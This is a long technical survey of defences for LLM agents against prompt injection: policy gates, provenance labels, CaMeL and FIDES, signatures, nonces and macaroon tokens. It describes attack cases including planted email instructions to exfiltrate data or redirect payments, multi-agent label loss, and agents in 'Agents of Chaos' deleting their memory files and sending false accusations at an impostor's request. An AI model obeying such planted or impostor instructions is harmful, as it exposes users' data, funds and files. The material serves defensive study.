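Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. A language model reads the request and drafts a policy that allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack account, so the policy must expand to allow reading mail and posting to Slack. Once the agent learns the user's Slack name, the policy can restrict posts to that name. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows sending email, so the gate blocks the call.

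The danger is that planted text might persuade the drafting model to add such a rule. Progent therefore compares each proposed policy P′ with the current policy P. If A(P) is the set of all calls that P allows, the new policy takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

that is, when it allows nothing that the old one did not. A solver, a program that settles logical questions of this kind, does the comparison. Any other update needs approval. Planted text can propose a wider policy, but cannot put it into force without that approval.

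In the revised evaluation on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, Progent cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%. Shi and colleagues show task utility only in a chart, but Singh and Srinivasa report that, without attacks, it fell from 79.4% to 76.3% when Progent was added. Under attack, utility rose from 54.0% to 61.3% because fewer attacks diverted the agent from its task.

However, Shi and colleagues measured the 1.0% with Progent's guarantee switched off, because they simulated a careless user by approving every wider policy automatically. Most of the protection came from the first draft of the policy, which the model wrote before reading any untrusted input. With that draft fixed for the whole task, attack success was 2.5%. When a careful person reviewed the first draft and every expansion, attack success fell to 0%. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so this review need not take long,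 but it depends on the person noticing a bad rule.

The researchers also left out two attacks that steer the agent to a different legitimate hotel. If the task requires the agent to be free to choose a hotel, rules on tools and arguments can't stop these attacks, because the policy allows the harmful choice.

### Who writes the policy

Someone who knows the business can write precise rules, as Reddy and colleagues did for the airline. Their four gates raised the share of tasks that GPT-4o mini completed correctly from 29.6% to 42.0%, because a forbidden change to a booking also counts as a failed task. Almost all of the gain came from the cancellation gate, which fired 161 times and was right every time. Another gate was right only 5% of the time. An operator should measure each rule separately, because the overall score can improve even when one rule mostly blocks legitimate work.

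Hand-written rules can also fit a test too closely. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) attacked an agent on a real virtual machine with test accounts for email, chat and a cryptocurrency wallet. With GPT-5.3-Codex as the model, 27.2% of attacks succeeded. A text filter and a gate with seven custom rules cut the success rate to 0%. On ordinary tasks, the gate sent eight of 899 calls to a person and blocked one. But the researchers wrote the rules for the attacks in their own benchmark, and the rules did not cover many of the tools used in the ordinary tasks. The results show that a few rules can stop known attacks while interrupting few ordinary calls, but not how well the same rules would work against new attacks.

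Different people can write the policies that the gate checks. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), the owner of the data writes the main policy, and a separate policy for each agent can only narrow it, so a mistake in an agent's policy cannot let that agent do more than the owner allowed. The gate's credential limits what both policies can allow.

Software can turn the written policies that many companies already have into checks on an agent's actions. *NOMOS* (2026) does this and also looks for rules that block a step needed to satisfy them. One draft rule for a shop blocked all customer lookups until the agent had verified the customer's identity, but the agent needed a lookup to do that. Four of the 53 candidate rules for the shop had this problem.

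### Rules that a model drafts

No one can write a new policy for every request to an office assistant, so Progent and ToolFence have a model draft one from the request. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) has a model draft general rules before deployment and then freezes them. In all three, ordinary code makes the final comparison between an action and the policy or rules, but that comparison still depends on what a model wrote.

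| Policy | What ordinary code decides | What untrusted text can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | Whether each call fits the rules | Which permitted calls the agent proposes |
| Progent | Whether each call fits the rules, and whether an update widens them | The same, plus proposed updates and an approver's view of them |
| ToolFence | Whether each call fits a permission | The same as for hand-written rules, plus a reviewing model's decision to add a permission |
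| ActGov | Whether the recorded facts about a call satisfy the rules | The same as for hand-written rules, plus facts that a model extracts from text |

ToolFence's drafting model reads only the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools. If the user asks to pay $100 to a company called BillPay, the model drafts a permission for one payment with exactly that recipient and amount. A planted account number fails the check, and so does a second payment. When the user has not given a value, the permission can specify the source it must come from, such as a particular bill. Checking the source requires a record of where each value came from.

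The first draft may omit a step that the task turns out to need, so a separate model can review the agent's proposal and add a permission. Li and colleagues tested each part's contribution using Llama 3.3 70B on the ASB benchmark. Removing the checks on argument values raised attack success from 5.1% to 24.0%. Removing the reviewing model left attack success about the same, at 4.8%, but lowered task utility under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%.

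On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, ToolFence cut attack success from 21.2% to 0%, while task utility fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. It did much worse on AgentLAB, whose attacks spread their instructions over many records in a long task: 29.4% of attacks still succeeded with Qwen3-max and 38.3% with Llama. Such attacks can make a harmful step look necessary to the task, and the reviewing model may then grant too broad a permission.

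The drafting model can also be wrong without any planted text, if the user's request is wrong. All five unauthorised calls that passed ToolFence's full set of checks came from one task, in which the user's request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's. The payment matched the request, so comparing the two could not stop it.

ActGov drafts its rules ahead of time so that people can check them. GPT-5.5 proposed rules over ten rounds, using tool descriptions, ordinary tasks and records of successful attacks. In each round, a solver searched for any combination of facts in which the rules would break a stated security requirement. Administrators reviewed the resulting rules, which did not change after that.

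On AgentDojo cases not used in the drafting, no attack succeeded against any of four agent models. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, task utility fell from 87.8% to 75.5%. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer and less predictable tasks, attack success fell from 8.6% to 0.7% and utility from 76.7% to 60.0%.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests with the same model, Progent kept more utility than ActGov on AgentDojo (81.6%) but far less on AgentDyn (21.7%). The comparison somewhat favours ActGov, which had learned from half of each benchmark's attack cases. ActGov's utility fell to 10.0% when the researchers applied its AgentDojo rules to AgentDyn. The rules still stopped every attack, mainly by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. A company would probably have to redraft such rules whenever it gave its agent new tools or a new kind of work.

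The solver's proof covers every combination of recorded facts, but it cannot show that the facts are true. Ordinary code records some of them, such as which tool the agent has called. For others, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source, a model reads the text and picks an answer from a fixed list. The list limits what planted text can make the model answer, but the text could still get it to mark a stranger's account number as the user's own. The program would then apply its rules correctly to a false fact.

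## Can a permission depend on where the data came from?

Suppose a user asks an agent to send a contract to dana@example.com. In a second case, the user names only Dana, and the agent finds the address on a web page that anyone can edit. The agent proposes the same tool call in both cases, so a gate that checks only the tool and its arguments has to treat them alike. A list of approved recipients helps only if the operator already knows Dana's address. In ActGov, a model decides whether an argument came from an untrusted source, and planted text can mislead it. Ordinary code is more reliable if it records the source of each piece of data on arrival and keeps that record attached to the data while the agent works.

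### Labels and how they combine

Such a record is a provenance label, attached to a piece of data to show where it came from and what it may be used for. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses labels with two parts. The integrity part marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality part lists the people who may read it. For example, when a tool reads an email, the code around the tool might mark the body as untrusted and list the sender and recipients as its readers.

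If software makes a new value z from x and y, their labels combine:

z is trusted ⇔ x is trusted and y is trusted

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If one document is labelled as readable by Ann, Ben and Cal, and another by Ben, Cal and Dee, only Ben and Cal may read a summary of both. A model's output gets the combined label of everything the model read, because nobody can tell exactly which parts influenced it. This rule is so cautious that one untrusted sentence in a long conversation makes every later output untrusted.

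Before each tool call, code compares the labels with a policy. A trusted-action rule permits a call only if trusted data alone led to it and its important arguments are trusted. A permitted-flow rule lets a call send data only if every recipient is already allowed to read it. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) require every data-sending call to satisfy at least one of these rules.

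To follow one address through such a system, suppose the user writes, "Send Dana the contract. Her new address is in her last email." A program for this task, with its labels as comments, might be:

```python
mail    = last_email(sender="Dana")              # untrusted
address = ask_reader("Find her address", mail)   # untrusted, because mail is
file    = get_file("contract.pdf")               # readers: the user, the lawyers
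send_file(file, to=address)                      # untrusted recipient: blocked
```

If the user had typed the address, it would be trusted and the call would run, even though the tool would receive the same text. The call would also satisfy the permitted-flow rule if the address belonged to one of the lawyers, because they are already allowed to read the contract.

### Two models and an interpreter

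The program above resembles the ones that CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, writes and runs. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how CaMeL grew out of his 2023 proposal, the dual-LLM pattern. In that pattern, a planning model can use tools but reads only the user's request, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. The quarantined model stores its answers under names such as "address", and the planning model can use a name without seeing the answer. Text in an email therefore cannot make the planning model add a tool call.

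The email can still change the quarantined model's answer. The model might return a stranger's address as Dana's, and the planned call would then send the contract to the stranger. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example in which the quarantined model copies private notes into a reply the agent was going to send anyway. Both attacks succeed without adding a call, so CaMeL also needs labels.

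Before any untrusted text arrives, CaMeL's planning model turns the whole request into a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line. It calls the tools, passes untrusted text to the quarantined model and stores each result with its label. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, but unlike Hardy's capabilities, they describe data and do not grant access. Each tool has a policy, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes as a Python function that the interpreter evaluates when the program reaches the call. If the policy does not allow the call, the interpreter can block it or ask the user.

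CaMeL's developers report in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) that it solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, against 84% for an undefended agent. Later tests by other researchers found larger losses. For *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands ran CaMeL three times on each of the benchmark's 16 banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, it completed 66.7% with the policy checks off and 37.5% with them on. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but solved only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The setups differ too much for these results to refute the 77%. But the banking comparison changed only the policy checks, and turning them on reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half.

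Garby and colleagues also looked separately at the protection provided by the plan and by the labels. In 97 of the 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack, the attacker needed a call or a file that the user's task would never involve, so fixing the plan in advance was generally enough. The labels mattered in the other 47. With another model, MiMo-v2.5, CaMeL resisted 138 of 141 attacks in this group with the checks off and all 141 with them on, a small gain for such a large loss of utility. However, AgentDojo's attacks were not designed to defeat CaMeL, and attacks aimed at the values in its plans might succeed more often.

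Other ways of enforcing similar policies also reduce the number of tasks agents complete. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) have the agent write programs in Haskell, whose type checker can reject a program before it runs. In one of their examples, a bibliography tool accepts only values of a type called "Trusted", which the agent can get only by fetching them from an approved database. A program that tries to write an invented entry fails the check. According to Garby and colleagues, this system completed 15 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks without information-flow policies and eight with them, because many tasks require moving data in ways that no secure policy would allow.

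### Labels inside the agent's loop

CaMeL's planning model must write its program before it receives any results. The program can contain branches, but no steps can be added once it is running. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the usual loop, in which the model chooses each tool call after the previous one returns. FIDES labels the conversation itself. When a tool returns data that would make the conversation untrusted, FIDES stores the data in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name.

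The model can pass the variable to a later call or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. It can also read the contents itself, but the whole conversation then becomes untrusted, and the trusted-action rule blocks any consequential call that follows.

Sometimes the model needs only a small part of what the variable holds. Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails and, if one requests a meeting, add it to the calendar. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no. A policy may let the planning model see that answer, since a yes or no can hardly contain an instruction. An attacker could still cause a wrong answer that leads the agent to add an unwanted calendar entry.

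Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, without these restricted answers. With policy checks on, FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four environments, and an ordinary agent completed 42%. Without checks, the ordinary agent completed 84%. When both agents used o1, an early reasoning model that made fewer mistakes with the variables, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from about 8 points to 16.

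No attack got past the policies, which was to be expected because the researchers had marked as untrusted every data field that the benchmark's attacks used. An operator has to label the fields without knowing which ones attackers will use.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that these comparisons overstate how much labels lower an agent's score. The undefended agent is scored as if a person had approved every consequential call, while the agent with labels gets no approvals. In practice, many agents ask before every consequential call, and labels can limit those questions to calls that the policy does not already allow. Their agent, Prudentia, can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which changes its label to trusted. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. On AgentDojo, Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer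 human decisions than FIDES. But an endorsement covers the whole email, so a user who overlooks a planted item makes that item trusted too.

### Two policies in one system

Differences between CaMeL and FIDES could come from their designs, their models or their policies. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, isolated the effect of the policy by running two policies in the same system, FORGE. FORGE records every message, tool call and result in a graph, with an arrow from each item to anything it may have influenced. Before a call runs, FORGE follows the arrows back and applies the policy to what it finds. A rule might block an email to an outsider if the email's history includes both untrusted text and a confidential file.

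One of the two policies came from FIDES. The other, which the researchers call a provenance policy, checks the source of each important argument separately. They ran both policies five times with GPT-4o on 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked ones. In all three configurations below, software also repeated the user's request to the model after each batch of tool results.

| Configuration | Task utility, no attack | Task utility under attack | Attack success rate |
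|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| With FIDES's policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| With the provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The two policies were about equally secure, since the difference between 0.6% and 0.9% is within the variation between runs. Most of the remaining successes were Slack calls that FORGE had blocked but AgentDojo counted because the agent had attempted them. Without these, the rates were 0.3% and 0.2%. The rest were final answers that recommended an attacker's hotel, which FORGE could not stop because it checks only tool calls.

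Utility differed so much because the policies differ in what they allow once the agent has read something untrusted. Suppose a user asks the agent to read a supplier's notice and then pay $100 to an account number the user typed. Once the notice is in the conversation, FIDES's policy blocks the payment, wherever the account number came from. The provenance policy allows the payment because the number appears in the user's request.

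The full FIDES system could often avoid this problem by keeping the notice in a variable. Palumbo and colleagues applied its policy to AgentDojo's ordinary agent, which has no such variables, so the 33.2% figure is for the policy alone.

The provenance policy needs more rules because an argument's source does not always show whether the call is right. If a user asks the agent to delete the largest file, the agent has to get the file's name from a listing, but the names of all the other files come from there too. FORGE works out which file is largest from the listing and allows the deletion only if the names match. It also checks that the user asked for a deletion. However, developers have to anticipate each kind of request that needs an extra rule. No rule covered a hotel's price or rating, and in a few runs without the repeated request, an attacker got the agent to book the most expensive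 hotel in Paris. Progent had the same difficulty with hotels.

The system in *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) learns from past runs which sources are normal for each argument, so no one has to write rules. On AgentDojo and AgentDyn, it blocked 94.3% of injections that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed about 95% of legitimate runs. But the agent's own model reports where each argument came from, and a second model judges the doubtful cases. Planted text might influence either model, so these measured rates are not a guarantee.

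### What the guarantee covers

In the notation of Kolluri and colleagues, slightly simplified, the guarantee for a call to tool f with arguments a₁, …, aₙ is:

the call runs ⇒ label(f) ⊑ limit(f), and label(aᵢ) ⊑ limit(f, i) for every argument aᵢ

Here label(f) is the label of the data that led to the call, the limits come from the policy, and ⊑ means "no more restricted than". FIDES's trusted-action rule, for example, prevents untrusted data from leading to a payment. CaMeL also requires every call to come from the program its planning model wrote. Untrusted data can decide which of the program's branches runs, but it cannot add a branch. These restrictions hold even if the quarantined model follows planted text.

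The guarantee covers where data goes but not whether it is true. An email might cause the quarantined model to write an empty or false summary, and the policy may well allow the agent to send it. FIDES also does not cover what an observer can infer from the agent's behaviour. If the agent sends an alert only when a balance is low, anyone who sees the alert can infer that the balance is low.

The code that carries the labels has to check every call, like Anderson's reference monitor, and also keep every label correct. Garby and colleagues found errors in CaMeL's interpreter. When a program inserted an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, the result counted as trusted. A variable could also reveal a secret but keep a public label, because the line that would have changed the label was in a branch that did not run. The researchers wrote their own language for agents, with a computer-checked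 proof that rules out such errors.

### A wrong policy or a forged request

A policy can contain mistakes that no one notices, and even perfect code will enforce them. Palumbo and colleagues had a language model translate an airline's written rules into FORGE's policy language five times. Each translation matched a judging model's decisions throughout its recorded test runs. On 15 new trials, two did as well as a policy written by hand, but one failed five times because it blocked legitimate cancellations. It required a particular kind of reason for every cancellation, although the airline required one only for claims on travel insurance. The mistake had not shown up in the recorded runs because they contained no cancellation that the airline would have allowed.

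That policy was too strict, and customers would probably complain about it, but nobody complains about a policy that is too loose until someone exploits it. Labels also don't help when the user's request lets untrusted text direct the agent, for example by telling the agent to follow the instructions in a document. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes this limit for agents that operate screens.

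Labelling data by its source relies on the assumption that the request came from the user. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, showed how this assumption can fail when agents pass work to each other. They connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL but without extra policies on its data. A coordinating agent got information about job applicants from a database agent and asked a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague. The database contained planted text. The coordinating agent handled that text as untrusted data, but the label was lost when it included the text in its written request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent's planning model treated the planted text as an instruction, so the agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider, even though each agent had followed its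 own plan.

The researchers' fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, so untrusted values arrive as variables with their labels attached. On a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL running separately in each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The failure was rare in the benchmark, but an attacker who knows how the agents are connected can try to cause it.

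A single agent has the same weakness if a stranger can write to it through the channel meant for its user. Suppose a fraudster sends the invoice agent a new account number through the finance director's chat account. CaMeL would plan the payment from that message and label the account number as trusted, so the payment would pass a policy that requires a trusted recipient.

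## What does a signature on a message prove?

The agent accepted the fraudster's message because it came through the finance director's chat account. Anyone who controls that account, or imitates it well enough, can use the director's authority over the agent. A signature ties a message to a private key instead of a chat account, and the director can keep that key where neither the chat service nor the agent can access it.

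### Agents that trusted a display name

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, show what can happen when agents judge identity without such a key. They set up six agents on isolated virtual machines, with email accounts, lasting memory, the ability to run commands and access to the chat service Discord. Each agent had an owner, and over two weeks twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

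One researcher changed their display name to match that of an agent's owner. In their existing channel, the agent detected that the account's permanent user ID was still the researcher's and refused to comply. The researcher then opened a private channel under the same false name. The agent had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted the name as proof of identity. It deleted the files that held its memory and tool settings, and the researcher was able to reassign administrative access. In a later test, an impostor got the same agent to email all its contacts a false accusation about a named person.

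Two other agents received an email from someone who claimed to be their real owner and warned that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. The agents correctly rejected the claim, but they did so by messaging the owner's Discord account and taking the reply as proof, even though a thief in control of the account would have sent the same reply.

The study looked for examples of failure and did not estimate how often they occur. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. In another test, an agent dismissed fake administrator tags in more than 14 variations.

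Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's instructions. This would help against an attacker who copies the owner's name, especially if ordinary code compared the IDs. It would not help against an attacker who steals the owner's account, because messages from that account carry the right ID.

### Signing and checking

A signature scheme uses a pair of keys, which software generates together. The signer keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who needs to check signatures. Suppose the finance director wants the invoice agent to use a supplier's new account. Software on the director's own device might prepare this message:

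```text
from:     finance-director
to:       invoice-agent
action:   set account for Northgate Supplies to 41-7730
issued:   2026-12-04 09:00
expires:  2026-12-04 09:10
nonce:    8c41e29b
```

The software then computes a digest of the message m. This is a short value, H(m), that comes out completely different if anyone changes a single character. The private key turns the digest into a signature σ:

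σ = Sign(private key, H(m))

The recipient's software computes the digest of the message it received and checks it with the public key:

Verify(public key, H(m), σ) = valid or invalid

If someone alters the account number in transit, the digest no longer matches and the check fails. A forger can compute the digest of a new message but, if the scheme is sound, cannot produce a valid signature for it without the private key. Signing and verifying are fast. In *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI*, Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2026) measured about 0.02 milliseconds to sign and 0.07 to verify with Ed25519, a widely used scheme.

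The operator has to get the director's public key in advance, through a reliable channel. If the software accepted a public key sent with the message, a fraudster could send their own.

A signature covers exact bytes, so the check fails if another program writes the same record differently, for example with the fields in another order. *MemLineage* (2026), a system that signs the entries in an agent's memory, therefore requires every record to use the same encoding. It also rejects malformed records before checking any signature.

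Ordinary code has to check the signature before a message can authorise anything. If the software only added the words "signature valid" to the model's input, planted text could include the same words. For the invoice agent, a program could verify the director's message and write the new account number into a table that the agent cannot change. The policy gate would then allow payments only to accounts in that table.

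### Codes made with a shared key

Many systems use a message authentication code instead of a signature. The sender and the recipient share a secret key, which the sender uses to compute a short code from the message. The recipient repeats the calculation and compares the two codes. The usual method, HMAC, is even faster than a signature. Ali and colleagues verified an HMAC code in 0.0014 milliseconds.

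The drawback of a shared-key code is that anyone who can check it can also make one. If five agents share a key to check the director's instructions, any of them can forge an instruction, and so can a thief who copies the key. With signatures, the agents need only the public key, which can't be used to forge instructions. A signature can also help settle a dispute, because an auditor can check it without being able to make one. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested HMAC codes and notes that they do not offer this kind of public proof. HMAC codes are a reasonable choice when one operator runs both ends, as when a program checks records that it stored earlier.

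### Recipient, expiry and nonce

A copied message has the same valid signature as the original. An attacker may therefore be able to do harm by sending a real instruction again or sending it to the wrong agent.

Email security had the first of these problems long before agents. Davis (2001), in *Defective Sign & Encrypt in S/MIME, PKCS#7, MOSS, PEM, PGP, and XML*, analysed standards for signing a message and then encrypting it. If Alice signed a message and encrypted it for Bob, Bob could decrypt it and re-encrypt the signed text for Charlie. Charlie would find Alice's valid signature and assume that she had written to him. In the words of an IETF draft on the same flaw, such a recipient "knows only who wrote the message". If the director signs "pay this invoice" without naming an agent, someone could forward the instruction to a subsidiary's agent, and both companies might pay. The signed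 text therefore has to name the recipient.

An expiry time prevents an old instruction from taking effect after circumstances have changed. A nonce, a number that the sender uses only once, prevents a second use before the expiry time. The recipient's program keeps a list of the nonces it has accepted and can drop each one when its message expires. The full rule for the invoice agent is:

accept m ⇔ the signature is valid, the recipient is this agent, issued ≤ now < expires, and the nonce is new

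The token that Ali and colleagues tested only partly protects against reuse. It includes a request number, so a token copied into a different request fails. But the token does not expire, and the program keeps no record of numbers already used, so it would accept an exact copy of the whole request.

Leong tested expiry times and nonces in a sandbox where agents could delete files. A program checked each record before it reached the model. The 750 records had codes made with the wrong key, altered text, expired timestamps, nonces that had already been used, or no code at all. The program rejected all of them, each for the right reason. This shows that the program followed its rules, but does not measure how well it would resist new attacks, because it was built to reject wrong codes.

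Testing revealed one mistake in the timing check. The program computed each record's age and rejected those that were too old, but a record dated ten minutes in the future had a negative age and passed. Leong corrected the rule. Only someone with the key could have exploited the mistake, but it would have let them make a record that stayed valid longer than intended.

The nonce check also depends on where the list is kept. In an earlier test, Leong presented 452 used tokens a second time to a single program with a single list, and the program rejected every one. If a company ran two copies of the program with separate lists, each copy could accept the same token once.

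### A valid signature on a harmful message

If all these checks pass, the recipient knows that someone or something with the director's private key signed these bytes for this agent, and that the message is recent and has not been used before. The account number can still be wrong, because the director may have copied it from a fraudster's letter or signed without reading it. A thief with the key could also produce valid signatures. A supplier that has no key cannot sign its invoices.

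Ali and colleagues measured what signature checks add to ordinary rules. They generated 2,000 artificial requests, including 101 with compromised credentials. Rules on roles, customers and risk stopped 93 of these. The other eight looked legitimate, but the signature check stopped them all because six had tokens signed with an attacker's key and two had tokens copied from other requests. The check made no difference to prompt injection, because the injection requests had genuine tokens. With or without it, 96 of the 206 injection requests succeeded. These rates reflect how the researchers generated the requests, so they do not predict the rates in real attacks.

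Leong tested the same limit with real models. If a program imports outside documents into an agent's memory and adds a valid code to each record, a stranger's document containing a request to delete files gets a valid code too. Leong tried such requests with three models, using a separate gate to control deletion. When the agent had no permission to delete, the gate blocked all 123 of its attempts. When it had permission for one temporary folder, the gate blocked all 83 attempts to delete something elsewhere, but when the document named files inside that folder, the agent deleted them in 31 of 42 trials. The limit on output length had cut off some of one model's calls, and in a repeat with a higher limit, the agent deleted the files in 36 of 42 trials.

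The code proved that the importing program had stored the record, and the deletion was within the agent's permissions. Neither check tested whether the user wanted the files deleted. Besides its own name, the importing program could record, for instance, that the text came from an unknown outsider, and a provenance rule could then use that label. The signature would protect the label from later changes, but the program would still have to choose the right label.

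### An agent with the signing key

Planted text can cause an agent that holds a signing key to sign a fraudulent message. Suppose the invoice agent can use the director's key, and planted text leads it to treat a stranger's account as the supplier's. The agent writes the payment instruction, signs it and sends it to the bank. The bank checks the signature and finds it valid, although the director has never seen the instruction.

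Storing the key in special hardware doesn't solve this problem. A security chip can prevent anyone from copying the key, but it signs whatever digest the software sends it, so an attacker who can influence the agent can get messages signed without stealing the key.

The user's key should therefore stay on a device or service that the agent cannot operate, such as a phone that displays a payment before the user signs it. The agent can have its own key, but a signature from that key proves only which agent made a request. The bank or the policy gate can then require the user's signature to authorize the payment and the agent's signature to record which agent requested it.

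Every legitimate signer also needs a key, and the operator has to replace old keys and cancel stolen ones. A stolen key can still produce valid signatures until every recipient stops accepting it. Leong's prototype didn't replace or cancel keys, since they lasted only as long as the program ran.

### Markers that the model interprets

Some defences are called "signatures" even though only the model checks them. *Signed-Prompt* (Suo, 2024) is an early example. Before the user's request reaches the model, separate software replaces a sensitive word, such as "delete", with a secret nonsense word. The model has been prompted or trained to issue a real deletion command only when it reads the secret word. An email that asks for a deletion uses the ordinary word, so the model should issue a harmless command instead.

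In Suo's tests, no unsigned deletion requests succeeded with either a prompted GPT-4 or a smaller model trained for the purpose. The smaller model carried out between 73% and 100% of the user's own signed requests, depending on how they were worded. The attackers did not adapt to the defence.

The secret word works more like a password than a signature. It is the same whichever file the user wants to delete, so it does not protect the rest of the request, and anyone who learns it can reuse it. It also works only if the model treats the two words differently.

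*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework that combines checks run by ordinary code with guidance for the model. The code computes a value from each prompt and its origin, and can reject a prompt that no longer matches that value. Written security rules and tags around outside text then guide the model. *A2AS* acknowledges that models may misread these rules or follow them only in part. The code can detect an altered email, but if a stranger's email arrives unaltered, only the model's reading of the tags and the framework's separate limits on tools can prevent harm.

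In *Encrypted Prompt* (Chan, 2025), code outside the model decides whether each action is allowed. The user's device attaches a protected list of current permissions to each request, and the server checks every proposed action against that list. In one example, a user asks for a recipe, and the web page the server fetches contains an instruction to email the user's password. The list permits fetching the page but not sending email, so the server blocks the email even though the model has followed the instruction. The server would still run any harmful action that the list permitted.

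### Prompts that can only add restrictions

Permissions like Chan's have to still apply when one agent passes work to another. In the test of connected CaMeL agents, the messaging agent treated everything from the coordinating agent as its user's request. A signature from the coordinating agent would not have helped, because that agent did send the message.

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, propose authenticated prompts, which include more than the sender's signature. Each prompt contains its text, a policy, and the text and signature of both the prompt it came from and the user's original request. A program at each tool verifies the signatures and applies the policy before the tool runs. When an agent writes a new prompt for another agent or a tool, the software computes the new policy from the old one:

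allowed(new) = allowed(old) ∩ allowed(tool) ∩ allowed(organisation)

denied(new) = denied(old) ∪ denied(tool) ∪ denied(organisation)

For numerical limits, such as calls per hour, the strictest applies. Each step can therefore remove permissions but never add them. Progent's automatic policy updates work the same way.

Suppose a user asks an agent to analyse quarterly sales, and the policy lets the agent read sales reports but not password files. Planted text in one report leads the agent to ask a second agent to find passwords. The second agent's prompt has a valid signature, but it also includes the original ban on password files, so the program that checks requests to the file tool refuses this one. The ban would still apply if the request passed through more agents.

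The software also numbers each step of a session and rejects any request with an old number, which serves the same purpose as a nonce. It records the steps in a chain of digests, each of which depends on the one before, so later inserting a false message into the agent's history breaks the chain.

The agents sign these prompts with their own keys, so an agent that has obeyed planted text can sign a harmful prompt. Rajagopalan and Rao accept this. They guarantee that the agent cannot exceed the original policy, but state that the scheme does not verify intent or prevent the misuse of legitimate permissions. With the connected CaMeL agents, the scheme would have blocked the email to an outsider only if the user's policy had limited the recipients. Rajagopalan and Rao call policy writing their biggest limitation. They also report that the system detected every attack in six categories with no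 false alarms, but they describe only one representative attack per category and leave the details of the evaluation to a later version. The argument from the intersection rule supports the scheme better than this result does.

### Tokens that their holder can narrow

An agent may also need to give another agent part of its access. Passing on its whole token would give away too much, and asking the issuing service for a narrower one each time adds delay. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced a token that any holder can restrict without asking the issuer. It was meant to replace web cookies, which are easy to steal and usually grant broad access.

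A macaroon is a list of restrictions, called caveats, protected by a chain of shared-key codes. The service that issues it has a secret key k and computes a first code from the token's identifier. Each new caveat produces a new code, with the previous code as the key:

s₀ = HMAC(k, identifier)

sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, caveatᵢ)

The holder receives the identifier, the caveats and only the last code. Suppose an office assistant has a macaroon for a project folder and wants another agent to read one contract. It adds the caveats "only contract.pdf", "read only" and "before 17:00", computes the three new codes and passes on the resulting token. The second agent could add a fourth caveat in the same way but could not remove one, because that would require an earlier code, and HMAC cannot be reversed to recover it. When the file service receives the token, it recomputes the chain from k and checks that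 the request satisfies every caveat.

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) applies this idea to agents by using a broker, a program of about 160 lines that checks every tool call without consulting a model. The broker issues a narrower, short-lived token each time one agent delegates to another. In the paper's tests, it blocked four attacks that succeeded without it: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an attempt to gain extra privileges and a compromised helper agent.

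*AGENTCAP* (2026) uses public-key signatures and states the narrowing rule for each delegated token. The new token must be for the same action and the same resource. Its number of permitted calls b′ and its expiry time e′ can be no greater than the original's, and the number of further delegations d′ must be smaller:

b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

The last condition means that every chain of delegation ends. A gateway also checks how many calls remain and whether anyone has cancelled the token, since both can change after the issuer signs it.

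A service needs the shared secret key to check a macaroon, and could use the same key to issue new ones. *AIP* (2026) therefore recommends macaroons for simple cases in which one organisation trusts all the services that check them. A token like Biscuit is safer between companies. *Vouchsafe* (2026) describes Biscuit as a series of blocks with public-key signatures, which a recipient can verify offline.

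*Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) points out that a basic macaroon is also a bearer credential, so whoever has it can use it. If planted text gets the assistant to email its token to a stranger, the stranger gets whatever access the caveats still allow. A caveat that names the agent allowed to use the token prevents this, if the service makes the agent prove its identity with its own key.

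## What do signatures protect when agents make payments?

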